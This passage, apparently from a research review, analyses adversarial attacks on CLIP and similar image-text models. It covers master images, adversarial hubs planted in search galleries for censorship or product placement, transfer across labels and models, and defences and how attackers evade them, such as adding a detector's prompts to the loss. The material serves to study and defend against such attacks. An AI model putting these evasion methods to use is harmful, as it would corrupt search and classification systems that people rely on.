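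The split also explains why attacks on many labels carry over so well. Averaging the embeddings of 25 unrelated labels keeps the shared mean but largely cancels the other parts. An embedding pointing exactly at that average would score 0.80 with a left-out, unrelated label, compared with 0.65 for one pointing at a single label. This is probably why Freiberger and colleagues' images outscored so many photographs of untargeted classes, and why the adversarial hubs did better when aimed at an average caption than at the most typical one. Averaging 20 breeds of dog also keeps the category part, which raises the score of a left-out breed from 0.85 to 0.92.

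A superclass label might gain more than a sibling label. If "canine" has the shared mean and the category part but no label part, its similarity to "wolf" is 0.92. If it also starts with the same score as "fox", 0.17, it overtakes "airplane" at $a = 0.37$, while "fox" does so at 0.50. This assumes that CLIP places "canine" in the middle of the canines, which is doubtful for words that rarely appear in captions.

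A limited search up to October 2026 found no published measurements of the similarity between CLIP's text embeddings of labels, so the sizes of the three parts in CLIP remain an open question. The evidence that a shared mean exists is better. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) finds that CLIP's image and text embeddings, before they are scaled to length 1, each form an ellipsoid centred away from the origin. Vectors centred away from the origin have a non-zero average, which they all share to some degree.

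The paper defines an embedding's conformity as its similarity to a whole representative set, and finds that conformity varies within each group. A move towards the average text would therefore raise some labels more than others, even if none were related to the target. An experimenter with only a few control labels could mistake a difference in conformity for a rise specific to related labels.

### Attacks that also push the original label down

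The simplest account describes an attack on the cosine similarity alone. An attack on the cross-entropy moves the image in a different direction, which comes from differentiating the target's log-probability:

$$\nabla_u \log p_c = 100\left(t_c - \sum_j p_j\, t_j\right)$$

If we ignore the rescaling to length 1, the direction at the start is close to $t_{\text{wolf}} - t_{\text{airplane}}$, because "airplane" has nearly all the probability. Both embeddings contain the shared mean, so the subtraction removes it.

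In the invented example, each unit of movement in this direction raises the score for "wolf" by 0.35 and "fox" by 0.20, lowers "airplane" by 0.35, and leaves "teapot" unchanged. "Wolf" overtakes "airplane" after 0.13 units and "fox" after 0.18. The sibling now needs about 1.4 times as much movement as the target, instead of nearly twice as much. "Teapot" also overtakes "airplane", after 0.40 units, but only because the score for "airplane" falls.

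The choice of loss could explain much of the disagreement over how general the rise is, because Freiberger and colleagues' loss rewards moving an image along the shared mean and cross-entropy doesn't. The direction of a cross-entropy attack also changes during the attack, and any penalty on "fox" matters mainly once "wolf" has the highest score.

### What the encoder allows

An attacker changes pixels, and the image encoder determines which embeddings the permitted changes can produce. The attacker may not be able to move the image's embedding straight towards $t_c$. Freiberger and colleagues report that an image they made by projected gradient descent looked like the original, but the cosine similarity between the two embeddings was only 0.29.

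If an embedding with a starting score of 0.18 moved that far straight towards a label, it would score about 0.99. In the experiment with paintings, no attack image scored above 0.55 with any title. Part of the shortfall arises because the attack aimed at many labels, and no single point can lie close to all of them. But much of the movement was probably in directions that barely changed the target scores. Such movement can raise or lower a sibling's score by chance, so transfer from any one image will be less regular than the formula implies.

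### Why images and texts lie apart

CLIP puts images and texts in separate regions, and this modality gap leaves room for an attack image to score higher than any real photograph. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) credit Liang and colleagues' *Mind the Gap* (2022) with observing the separation. The gap vector is the difference between the two groups' averages.

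It is odd that the gap survives training, since the training loss is lowest when each image coincides with its caption. Chowers and colleagues explain this by how training starts and proceeds:

1. Before training, the two networks put images and texts in two tight clusters. In 50 random initialisations of CLIP, the distance between the clusters was much larger than the distances within them.
2. The loss pulls each text towards its own image and pushes it away from the others. For texts nearest the image cluster the push is stronger, and for those farthest from it the pull is stronger. Each cluster therefore flattens along the direction of the gap.
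3. Once the clusters are flat, the pushes and pulls along the gap cancel. Training goes on aligning images with captions in the other directions.
4. When every image is nearer to its own caption than to any other, the loss is almost zero, and little force remains to close the gap.

The proofs depend on idealised conditions, such as tight clusters at the start and a nearly one-to-one matching later. Other researchers think the cause lies in the data, because one caption can suit many images. Chowers and colleagues accept that this is still unsettled in the literature.

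The gap ends up roughly at right angles to the differences between labels. This matters for transfer because moving an image along the gap towards the texts then raises every label's score by the same amount. Such a purely general rise can't change which label scores highest. In the invented example, an image at the exact centre of the texts would score 0.81 with every label, compared with about 0.3 for a well-matched photograph.

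### Moving images and texts closer together

Freiberger and colleagues partly closed the gap to test whether their images depend on it. They calculated the gap vector $\Delta$, the average image embedding minus the average text embedding, from ImageNet's training images and labels. They subtracted a quarter of $\Delta$ from every image embedding and added a quarter to every text embedding, which halves the distance between the averages (before any rescaling). They chose a quarter because it preserved most of the model's accuracy.

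The table shows the percentage of outperformed images (POI) on the 25 targeted ImageNet classes, for images made on the original model and for new images made on the shifted model.

| Method | Made on original, tested on original | Made on original, tested on shifted | Made on shifted, tested on shifted | Made on shifted, tested on original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% | 76.64% |
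| Projected gradient descent | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% | 52.88% |
| Evolutionary search | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% | 48.56% |

Freiberger and colleagues take the collapse of the old images, and the weaker results of the new ones, as strong support for a link between the attack and the gap. The algebra of the shift supports them and shows what kind of link it is. Before rescaling, the score of an image $u$ with a text $t$ on the shifted model is

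$$(u - \lambda\Delta)\cdot(t + \lambda\Delta) = u\cdot t + \lambda\,u\cdot\Delta - \lambda\,\Delta\cdot t - \lambda^2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ is 0.25. Only the first two terms depend on the image, and the second, $\lambda\,u\cdot\Delta$, doesn't involve the text. The shift therefore changes an attack image's lead over a real photograph by the same amount for every label. If $u\cdot\Delta$ is 0.40 for the photograph and 0 for the attack image, the attack image loses 0.10 relative to the photograph on "wolf", "fox" and "teapot" alike.

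If the gap is at right angles to the differences between real photographs, $u\cdot\Delta$ is nearly the same for all of them, so the shift should hardly affect how they rank against one another. The attack images fell from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom, so their $u\cdot\Delta$ must have been much lower than that of the photographs. This means their embeddings lay outside the region that photographs occupy, on the side towards the texts.

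This is good evidence for a general rise but almost no evidence about a semantic cause. All three images had 25 randomly chosen targets, and Freiberger and colleagues don't report how the shift affected the half-categories of dogs or vegetables. Chowers and colleagues prove that if the gap were exactly at right angles to the differences between labels, the shift wouldn't change the ranking of labels for any image. An attack that made CLIP classify an airplane as a wolf would then still work on the shifted model. Real gap vectors are only roughly at right angles, so the shift may change some classifications, but it is mainly a defence for search.

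The new images are harder to interpret. They may have relied on the half of the gap that remained, or matched the targets in some other way. They worked better on the original model than on the one Freiberger and colleagues made them for, which suggests that they too lay closer to the texts than photographs do.

Chowers and colleagues also find that closing the gap makes CLIP's answers more stable, but they tested this with noisy text embeddings and reworded texts, not with attacks on images. Rewording a text moved its embedding almost entirely within the region that texts occupy and hardly at all along the gap. Of the three parts, rewording therefore mainly changes those that distinguish texts from one another, so an image that gained only from the gap would keep its gain under almost any wording.

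Other defences adjust how images align with groups of texts. *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the model so that a subspace of image embeddings aligns with a subspace built from a prompt and its synonyms. Because synonyms share a category part and most of a label part, this could affect the specific rise, unlike a shift by a single vector.

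Zhu et al. (2025), in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, propose a defence that requires no training. They project the embeddings onto a subspace, then match several altered views of the image to several texts using optimal transport, which pairs two sets of points so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. They report an average improvement of 6.7% on ImageNet and its variants under attack by projected gradient descent. The gain suggests that misalignment between images and texts contributes to CLIP's vulnerability, but we can't tell from accuracy under attack alone whether a defence removed a general shift or something specific to the target.

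### Does the altered image carry the concept?

Fort goes further, arguing from his results with synonyms and descriptions that an image altered to match "dog" fits the classifier's broad concept of a dog, and that the attack doesn't exploit a brittle quirk of the model. Ilyas and colleagues had made a related argument about conventional classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that adversarial perturbations often contain patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the class in ordinary photographs.

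Fort's evidence doesn't establish this for CLIP. By the calculation above, any image that moves far enough towards "frog" also scores higher on "toad", because the two texts are close together in the embedding space. This holds whether the image has acquired froglike patterns or has moved to a part of the space that no photograph occupies. Success with new wordings shows that the text encoder places those wordings close together, and we would expect that success in either case.

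Freiberger and colleagues hold the opposite view, that the attack exploits regions of the embedding space where no natural images lie. Their evidence is the shift experiment, the similarity of 0.29 between the altered picture and its original, and the poor results with small budgets. The 0.29 would be more convincing with a comparison, such as the typical similarity between two unrelated photographs.

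They also tried to close off the empty regions by fine-tuning CLIP to match random noise and fooling images with a special label, updating the fooling image at every step to keep up with the model. The fine-tuned model gave the original fooling image low scores, but a new one made from scratch scored about as well on each target label as the average photograph does. One would expect this if the usable region is large, because training could block part of it and leave the rest open.

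But empty regions alone can't explain a targeted attack on a classifier. Moving along the gap raises the scores of all the labels together, so something else must make "wolf" score higher than "airplane".

### Which words match an attacked image

In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) examined a photograph of a valley that an attack had made CLIP classify as a stupa, a domed Buddhist monument. They scored the original and attacked images against ImageNet's 1,000 labels and 10,000 words drawn at random from a general vocabulary, then ranked the words by score.

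The highest-ranked labels had fairly similar meanings. Scores declined smoothly down the ranking for the original photograph, but for the attacked one, the adversarial labels at the top had abnormally high scores compared with the rest. A general rise would have increased all the scores and left the gaps between them much the same, so this attack seems to have specifically raised the scores of the target and related words by a large amount.

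This fits Fort's view better than the fooling master images do, but it is one image, and Zhang and colleagues present the words only in plots. The unusual spike also counts against a simple version of his view. If CLIP treated the attacked picture just like a photograph of a stupa, the picture's scores should decline about as smoothly as a real photograph's. Instead, the picture seems to match its target label in a way that ordinary photographs don't match theirs.

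Two other comparisons in the paper suggest the same thing. In a t-SNE plot of 30 CIFAR-10 images and their attacked versions, the two groups formed separate clusters, although t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two, can exaggerate such separations. Zhang and colleagues also scored 512 ImageNet photographs and their attacked versions on the prompt "a photo of a.", which names no object. The two groups differed far more on this score than on an estimate of how natural their pixels were.

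The blank prompt lay at the centre of the label texts in the plot, so it probably comes close to the shared mean, and an image's score with it is a cheap estimate of the general rise. Zhang and colleagues' proposed defence raises that score, on the assumption that attacks lower it. If the assumption is right, the general rise was negative in these attacks. They used AutoAttack, whose losses depend on differences between labels, so the absence of a positive general rise is what the algebra predicts. (The defence itself failed once an attack took it into account, with robust accuracy of 0.1%, but that doesn't affect these comparisons of CLIP's own embeddings.)

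The two views may therefore describe different attacks. An attack on cosine scores with many targets can succeed by moving the image embedding towards text embeddings in general, and Freiberger and colleagues' evidence comes from attacks of this kind. An attack on the cross-entropy with a single target has to raise that target's score relative to the other labels. The increase could come from real visual patterns or from an arbitrary direction that happens to match the word, and Fort's examples and the word rankings don't show which.

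### Comparing attacked images with photographs

Comparing attacked images with photographs instead of texts could separate the two explanations. An experimenter could alter pictures of airplanes to match the text "wolf", then measure how close their embeddings are to the average embeddings of real photographs of wolves, foxes and teapots. Comparing images with images avoids the modality gap, so moving towards texts in general would not raise an image's score. If the perturbation carries the concept of a wolf, the altered airplanes should move most towards the wolf photographs, less towards the fox photographs and hardly at all towards the teapots. If it only exploits an empty region of the embedding space, they should score highly on the text "wolf" without getting any closer to the wolf photographs than to the teapots.

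Gupta and colleagues used average photograph embeddings as targets, and an attack aimed at photographs will naturally move towards them. The attack here differs because it must use only the text.

Objects that look alike but have names with unrelated meanings provide another test of whether text similarity explains the rise. Mopuri and colleagues found that brain coral and jackfruit have similar surfaces, but their names should be no closer in meaning than those of most other pairs. The formula uses only the similarity of the two texts to predict how much an attack targeting "brain coral" should raise the score for "jackfruit". A much larger rise, repeated over many starting pictures, would mean that the attack had given the images some of the coral's visual features.

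## How far does this extend what an attacker can do?

Standard tests of CLIP's robustness give the attacker the label set. For example, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) assumes an attacker who has the model's weights, the class names and the text embedding of "a photo of a {class}" for each class. In practice, the operator of a zero-shot classifier picks the labels, may keep them private, and can change them after the attacker has uploaded an altered image. An attacker who doesn't know the labels has to guess them or rely on cross-label transfer.

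An attacker who doesn't have the classifier's list of labels can guess them fairly easily with CLIP. Anyone who has the image encoder's weights normally has the text encoder too, so they can type in any label and check how an altered image scores on it. How much the missing list matters depends on what the attacker wants.

An attacker who wants to make CLIP misclassify an image can usually tell the true label by looking at it. Li and colleagues found that the words around the class name make little difference. How broad the label is matters more. When Dong and colleagues attacked TeCoA's base classes, its superclass accuracy fell 45% as far as it did under a direct attack on the superclasses. An operator who sorts images into broad categories would therefore avoid more than half the damage from an attacker who expected narrow ones.

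A targeted attack is harder when the attacker doesn't know the label list, because the target has to outscore every other label on it. The labels most likely to outscore the target are related ones, whose scores the attack also raises. For example, if the target is "wolf" and the list also contains "coyote" and "husky", transfer helps an attacker who needs only some canine label but hinders one who needs "wolf". An attacker who knew the list could use the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes high scores for the other labels.

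An operator might also flag any image that scores above a fixed threshold for a single label. A general rise in scores across labels could then get an image flagged too, because the operator isn't comparing labels, which would cancel the rise.

### Classifiers with no labels in common

Conventional classifiers are a stricter test, because the attacker's own model may have no output for the target label. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...*, grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones. They trained the attacker's two networks on half of these and six target networks on the other half. The attack had two stages:

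1. The attacker runs ordinary pictures from their own classes through the target classifier and notes the answers. If it often labels house cats "big cat", then "house cat" can stand in for "big cat".
2. The attacker perturbs an image on their own networks to match the stand-in, with a budget of 16/255, and submits the result to the target classifier.

The table shows how often the target classifier then gave the intended label, averaged over the six networks.

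| Intended label | Stand-in | Success |
|---|---|---|
| terrier or retriever | spaniel | 69.2% |
| large vehicle | small vehicle | 65.3% |
| snake | lizard | 56.5% |
| big cat | house cat | 54.1% |
| beetle | insect | 32.0% |
| beetle | spider | 5.7% |
| large vehicle | boat | 2.1% |

All of these pairs had looked promising in the first stage, so a classifier's ordinary confusions don't reliably predict which attacks will work. Success also depended on the starting picture. Attacks that used "lizard" to reach "snake" succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures but 32% of clothing pictures.

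These results come from an attack on the networks' intermediate layers. A more common attack, on the output layer, averaged no more than 13.8% for any pair in this experiment. Most of the attacks on CLIP described so far work on its final scores, so they are more like the weaker method.

The experiment changed both the model and the labels, so it is hard to say which change caused the failures. A second experiment, with attacks from ImageNet classifiers to classifiers of places, suggests that the change of model accounts for much of the difficulty. Both sets of labels included "barn", but attacks on that label succeeded only 20.9% of the time. Attacks that used "mountain tent" to reach "campsite" succeeded 59.5% of the time.

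Transfer can also give an attacker a better starting point for refining images by querying the target classifier. Using "monkey" to reach the weasel family worked 24% of the time alone, and 81% of the time when the attacker could refine each image with 1,000 queries. The same number of queries without transfer worked 30% of the time.

An attacker who has CLIP's weights can enter "big cat" as a label and attack it directly, without using a related label as a stand-in. Cross-label transfer therefore adds less to an attack on CLIP than to one on a conventional classifier. It mainly saves the attacker from guessing the exact words the operator used for the label.

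### Planting an image in a search system

Search gives the attacker more to gain than classification, because one image can appear in the results for thousands of queries. Freiberger and colleagues describe three ways to misuse this:

- Censorship: planted images outrank the real results for a list of banned topics.
- Product placement: a picture of one product comes up first in searches for several other brands.
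- Disruption: unrecognisable images fill the results for a wide range of searches.

Ordinary adversarial images could do the same, but the attacker would need far more of them. To plant one, the attacker may need only an upload form or a web page that a search engine crawls.

Freiberger and colleagues did not test these attacks on a search system, so the adversarial hubs of Zhang and colleagues give a better idea of the damage. In their gallery of 5,000 photographs, ImageBind ranked the right photograph first for 48.4% of captions. After they added one hub, this fell to 10.9%. But the share with the right photograph in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because one image takes up one place in the results. One image is therefore enough for an advertiser, but a censor needs at least ten to clear a page of ten results.

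A hub built for one concept suits product placement best. It comes up in the searches the advertiser cares about, and the defence that stopped all-purpose hubs from ranking first had little effect on it. The attacker doesn't need to know what else is in the gallery or what users really search for. Hubs made from another collection's captions still worked, although all-purpose ones worked much less often.

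A hub that comes first among 5,000 photographs could come first much less often in a commercial search system, which may hold millions of images. With more real photographs to choose from, the best match for a query will usually score higher.

Hubs did worse when the query was an image instead of text. Zhang and colleagues searched a gallery of 200 bird photographs, one per species, using other bird photographs as queries. With one version of OpenCLIP, the hub ranked first for only 4.1% of queries, although it reached the top ten for 90.7%. The modality gap probably explains the difference. In ImageBind, a random image has an average similarity of 0.014 with texts and 0.292 with other images. A hub needs only a modest score to outrank real photographs on a text query, but on an image query it has to outrank photographs that are already close to the query.

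The closest test to a real product used an image-search example from Pinecone, which sells databases for embeddings. The example runs on a version of CLIP that Zhang and colleagues treated as unavailable to the attacker, so they made the hubs using a public version. The hubs ranked first for 7.5% of the bird queries and reached the top five for 31.7%. The search was not very accurate even before the attack, when a photograph of the right species ranked first for only 25.4% of queries. The researchers ran this experiment themselves on a small gallery, not on a service with customers.

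### Models the attacker can't inspect

Freiberger and colleagues also made master images for BLIP and SigLIP, two newer models that match images with text, and for a version of CLIP with a different image encoder, a ResNet. The images scored well above real photographs on the targeted labels with BLIP and SigLIP, but about the same as real photographs with the ResNet CLIP. Freiberger and colleagues conclude that the weakness is not confined to one model. But they made new images for each model, using that model's weights, so the test doesn't show that an image made for CLIP would work on SigLIP.

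Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by making hubs on three models and trying them on a fourth. The hubs worked on ImageBind and one version of OpenCLIP, but failed on another version of OpenCLIP and on AudioCLIP, a model that handles sound as well as images and text. The two successes are less impressive than they look because ImageBind shares the core of its image encoder with the OpenCLIP version the hubs worked on, so the attacker had in effect trained on a close copy of the target.

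Concept hubs made on ImageBind worked just as well on OpenCLIP. Hubs built for a cluster of similar captions ranked first for 100% of their intended captions, and hubs built around a single word ranked first for 26.1%. Transfer between other pairs of models was much weaker. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is not a major obstacle, because most real systems use one of a few encoders and an attacker can often guess which. That seems plausible for systems that use a public model unchanged, but less so for systems built on a company's own model.

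Attackers without a similar model can send images to the target system and adjust them according to the scores it returns. With 100,000 queries per hub, this partly worked on all four models, but the hubs ranked first for only 0.7% to 5.0% of captions and in the top ten for 15% to 23%. Freiberger and colleagues' evolutionary search also works without the model's weights and gave much better results, but it scored more than 500,000 candidates to produce its image of the ten paintings. Inkawhich and colleagues point out that a service can hinder such attacks by limiting how fast a user can query it.

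### From one task to another

Developers also adapt CLIP to other tasks, such as detecting objects in a picture. The adapted models start from the same weights, so an attack on CLIP might carry over to them. *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with CLIP and DenseCLIP, a version fine-tuned for object detection. All the attacks were untargeted, with a total budget of 8/255. The search column gives the share of queries for which the right result came first, and the detection column gives mean average precision, a standard accuracy score on which higher is better.

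| Attack made on | Search with CLIP | Detection with DenseCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 46.24% | 24.0 |
| CLIP only | 0.1% | 20.3 |
| DenseCLIP only | 42.08% | 0.0 |
| both at once | 39.1% | 0.0 |
| DenseCLIP, then CLIP | 0.24% | 5.1 |

An attack on either model ruined that model's results and left the other's mostly intact. Attacking both at once didn't fix this, because the two gradients often pointed in different directions and the detection task dominated. Liu and colleagues' method, in the last row, uses 6/255 of the perturbation budget against DenseCLIP and then the remaining 2/255 against CLIP. It works on both, but the attacker needs access to both models. That makes it closer to two attacks in one image than to an attack that transfers between models.

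The attack on DenseCLIP lowered CLIP's search accuracy by 9.0%, while the attack on CLIP lowered DenseCLIP's detection score by 15.8%. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but these figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that attacks made on detection or segmentation models often transfer better than attacks made on CLIP.

An attack that works across thousands of captions can still fail on a model fine-tuned from the same weights, such as a detector. Search and zero-shot classification compare every label with the same image embedding, so changing that embedding affects all of them. A detector also uses its own added layers and finer detail from the image, and there is no particular reason to expect the attack to disrupt these in a way that helps the attacker.

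### How visible the changes are

Freiberger and colleagues' master images needed a budget above 10/255, which leaves odd patterns that an attentive person might notice. They argue that this often doesn't matter, because a crawler may add an image to a database without anyone looking at it. A shopper who sees the image at the top of the results might still be suspicious, so visible patterns are a bigger problem for product placement than for disruption.

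The limit seems to depend on what share of the labels or captions the image must match. A budget of 8/255 was too small for a master image, but Zhang and colleagues' hubs ranked first for 62.8% of captions at that budget. They used a different model, so the comparison is rough. A master image has to score well on every label on its list, while a hub can fail on a third of captions and still do a great deal of harm. The gains for hubs shrank as the budget grew, with hubs ranking first for 85.1% of captions at 16/255, 90.5% at 32/255 and 91.5% at 64/255.

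### How easily the effect breaks

Blurring a square that covered only about 5% of a master image lowered its score by 0.1 to 0.2. The scores of real paintings fell less, by an amount that depended on which part was blurred. Freiberger and colleagues infer that the attack spreads its information over the whole image, which makes it sensitive to cropping and to anything that covers part of the image.

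Whether a loss of this size would defeat the attack depends on the image's lead:

- The image made by unrestricted gradient descent scored at least 0.54 on every title. After losing 0.2 it would still score 0.34, above every painting's score on its own title.
- The image made by projected gradient descent, which looks more natural, scored between 0.45 and 0.49. After losing 0.2 it would fall below most of the paintings.
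- The image from the evolutionary search had the smallest lead, and a loss of 0.1 would put it behind every painting. It also seemed to resist blurring better than the other two, so its actual loss may be smaller.

Colour may be another weak point. *FoCLIP* (2025) reports that images made to raise their CLIPscore, CLIP's measure of how well an image matches a text, lost much of that score when converted to greyscale.

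An operator could exploit this fragility by altering every image before scoring it, but this also makes searches for real images less accurate. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, common alterations such as JPEG compression, blurring and colour changes lowered the share of searches that ranked the right photograph first by an average of 14.1%. An attacker can also plan for these alterations when making a hub. Hubs made this way still ranked first for 24.6% of captions, well below 85.1% but far above the share for any unaltered photograph.

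### Detecting attacked images

Another option is to detect and remove attacked images. Freiberger and colleagues trained a conventional image classifier to recognise the patterns that projected gradient descent leaves. It correctly classified 99.01% of 10,000 test images, half of which were master images. All the attacked images were made with this one method to target 25 labels on one small version of CLIP, so the accuracy may not hold for the evolutionary search or for an attacker who tries to avoid the detector.

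Even a detector with 99% accuracy can raise too many false alarms in a large gallery. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary photographs, it will flag about 10,000 of them in a gallery of a million. If the attacker has planted ten images, almost every alarm will be false. The operator could accept this if the only effect is that some photographs are left out of the results, but probably not if a person has to check each one.

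Some defences change CLIP itself. Retraining it to give fooling images a special label failed against new fooling images, while adversarial fine-tuning and shifting the embeddings give partial protection.

CLIP can also serve as the detector. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) use it to score each image on ten prompts, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and compare the scores with those of 200 unaltered images. They measure success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random unaltered one, which would be 50% by chance. When the attacks targeted one conventional classifier, the AUC was about 98% for projected gradient descent but only 77% to 79% for two attacks that make subtler changes along the edges in the image.

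Krakover and colleagues didn't test their prompt-based detector on attacks against CLIP itself. It might detect master images, which scored higher than real paintings on the prompt "Random noise image". But the prompt's wording matters, since "A noisy image" was almost useless in their tests. An attacker who has CLIP's weights could also add the detector's prompts to the loss and try to keep the image's scores on them low.

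Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector, published in October 2026, uses cross-label transfer to detect attacks on CLIP. It scores each image on 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants, chosen separately from the labels under attack. A small neural network then classifies the pattern of scores as normal or abnormal. Summaries of the scores by category gave an AUC of 94.69% on their own, so an attack on one set of labels evidently changes the scores of others in a recognisable way. Some of the prompts may be closely related to the attacked labels, however, because those were also animals and vehicles in this test. Adding other features, including how the scores change under slight shifts, blurring and contrast changes, raised the AUC to 98.70%.

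Because the prompts are fixed, the operator can change the classifier's labels without replacing the prompts. Not every defence allows this. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) notes that one recent defence recovers the right answer through a secret mapping between classes, which limits its use with freely chosen labels.

The detector was much weaker against attackers who took it into account. Across three types of attack, the average AUC was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, compared with more than 98% on both when the attacks ignored the detector. At 79.3%, the detector scores an attacked image as less suspicious than an unaltered one in about a fifth of comparisons.

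If the operator of a search system runs the query-bank defence against hubs only periodically, a new hub goes unchecked until the next run. With a version of the defence that runs more than 100 times faster, all-purpose hubs ranked first for only 3.3% of captions, but they reached the top ten for 45.2%, compared with 12.2% under the full version.
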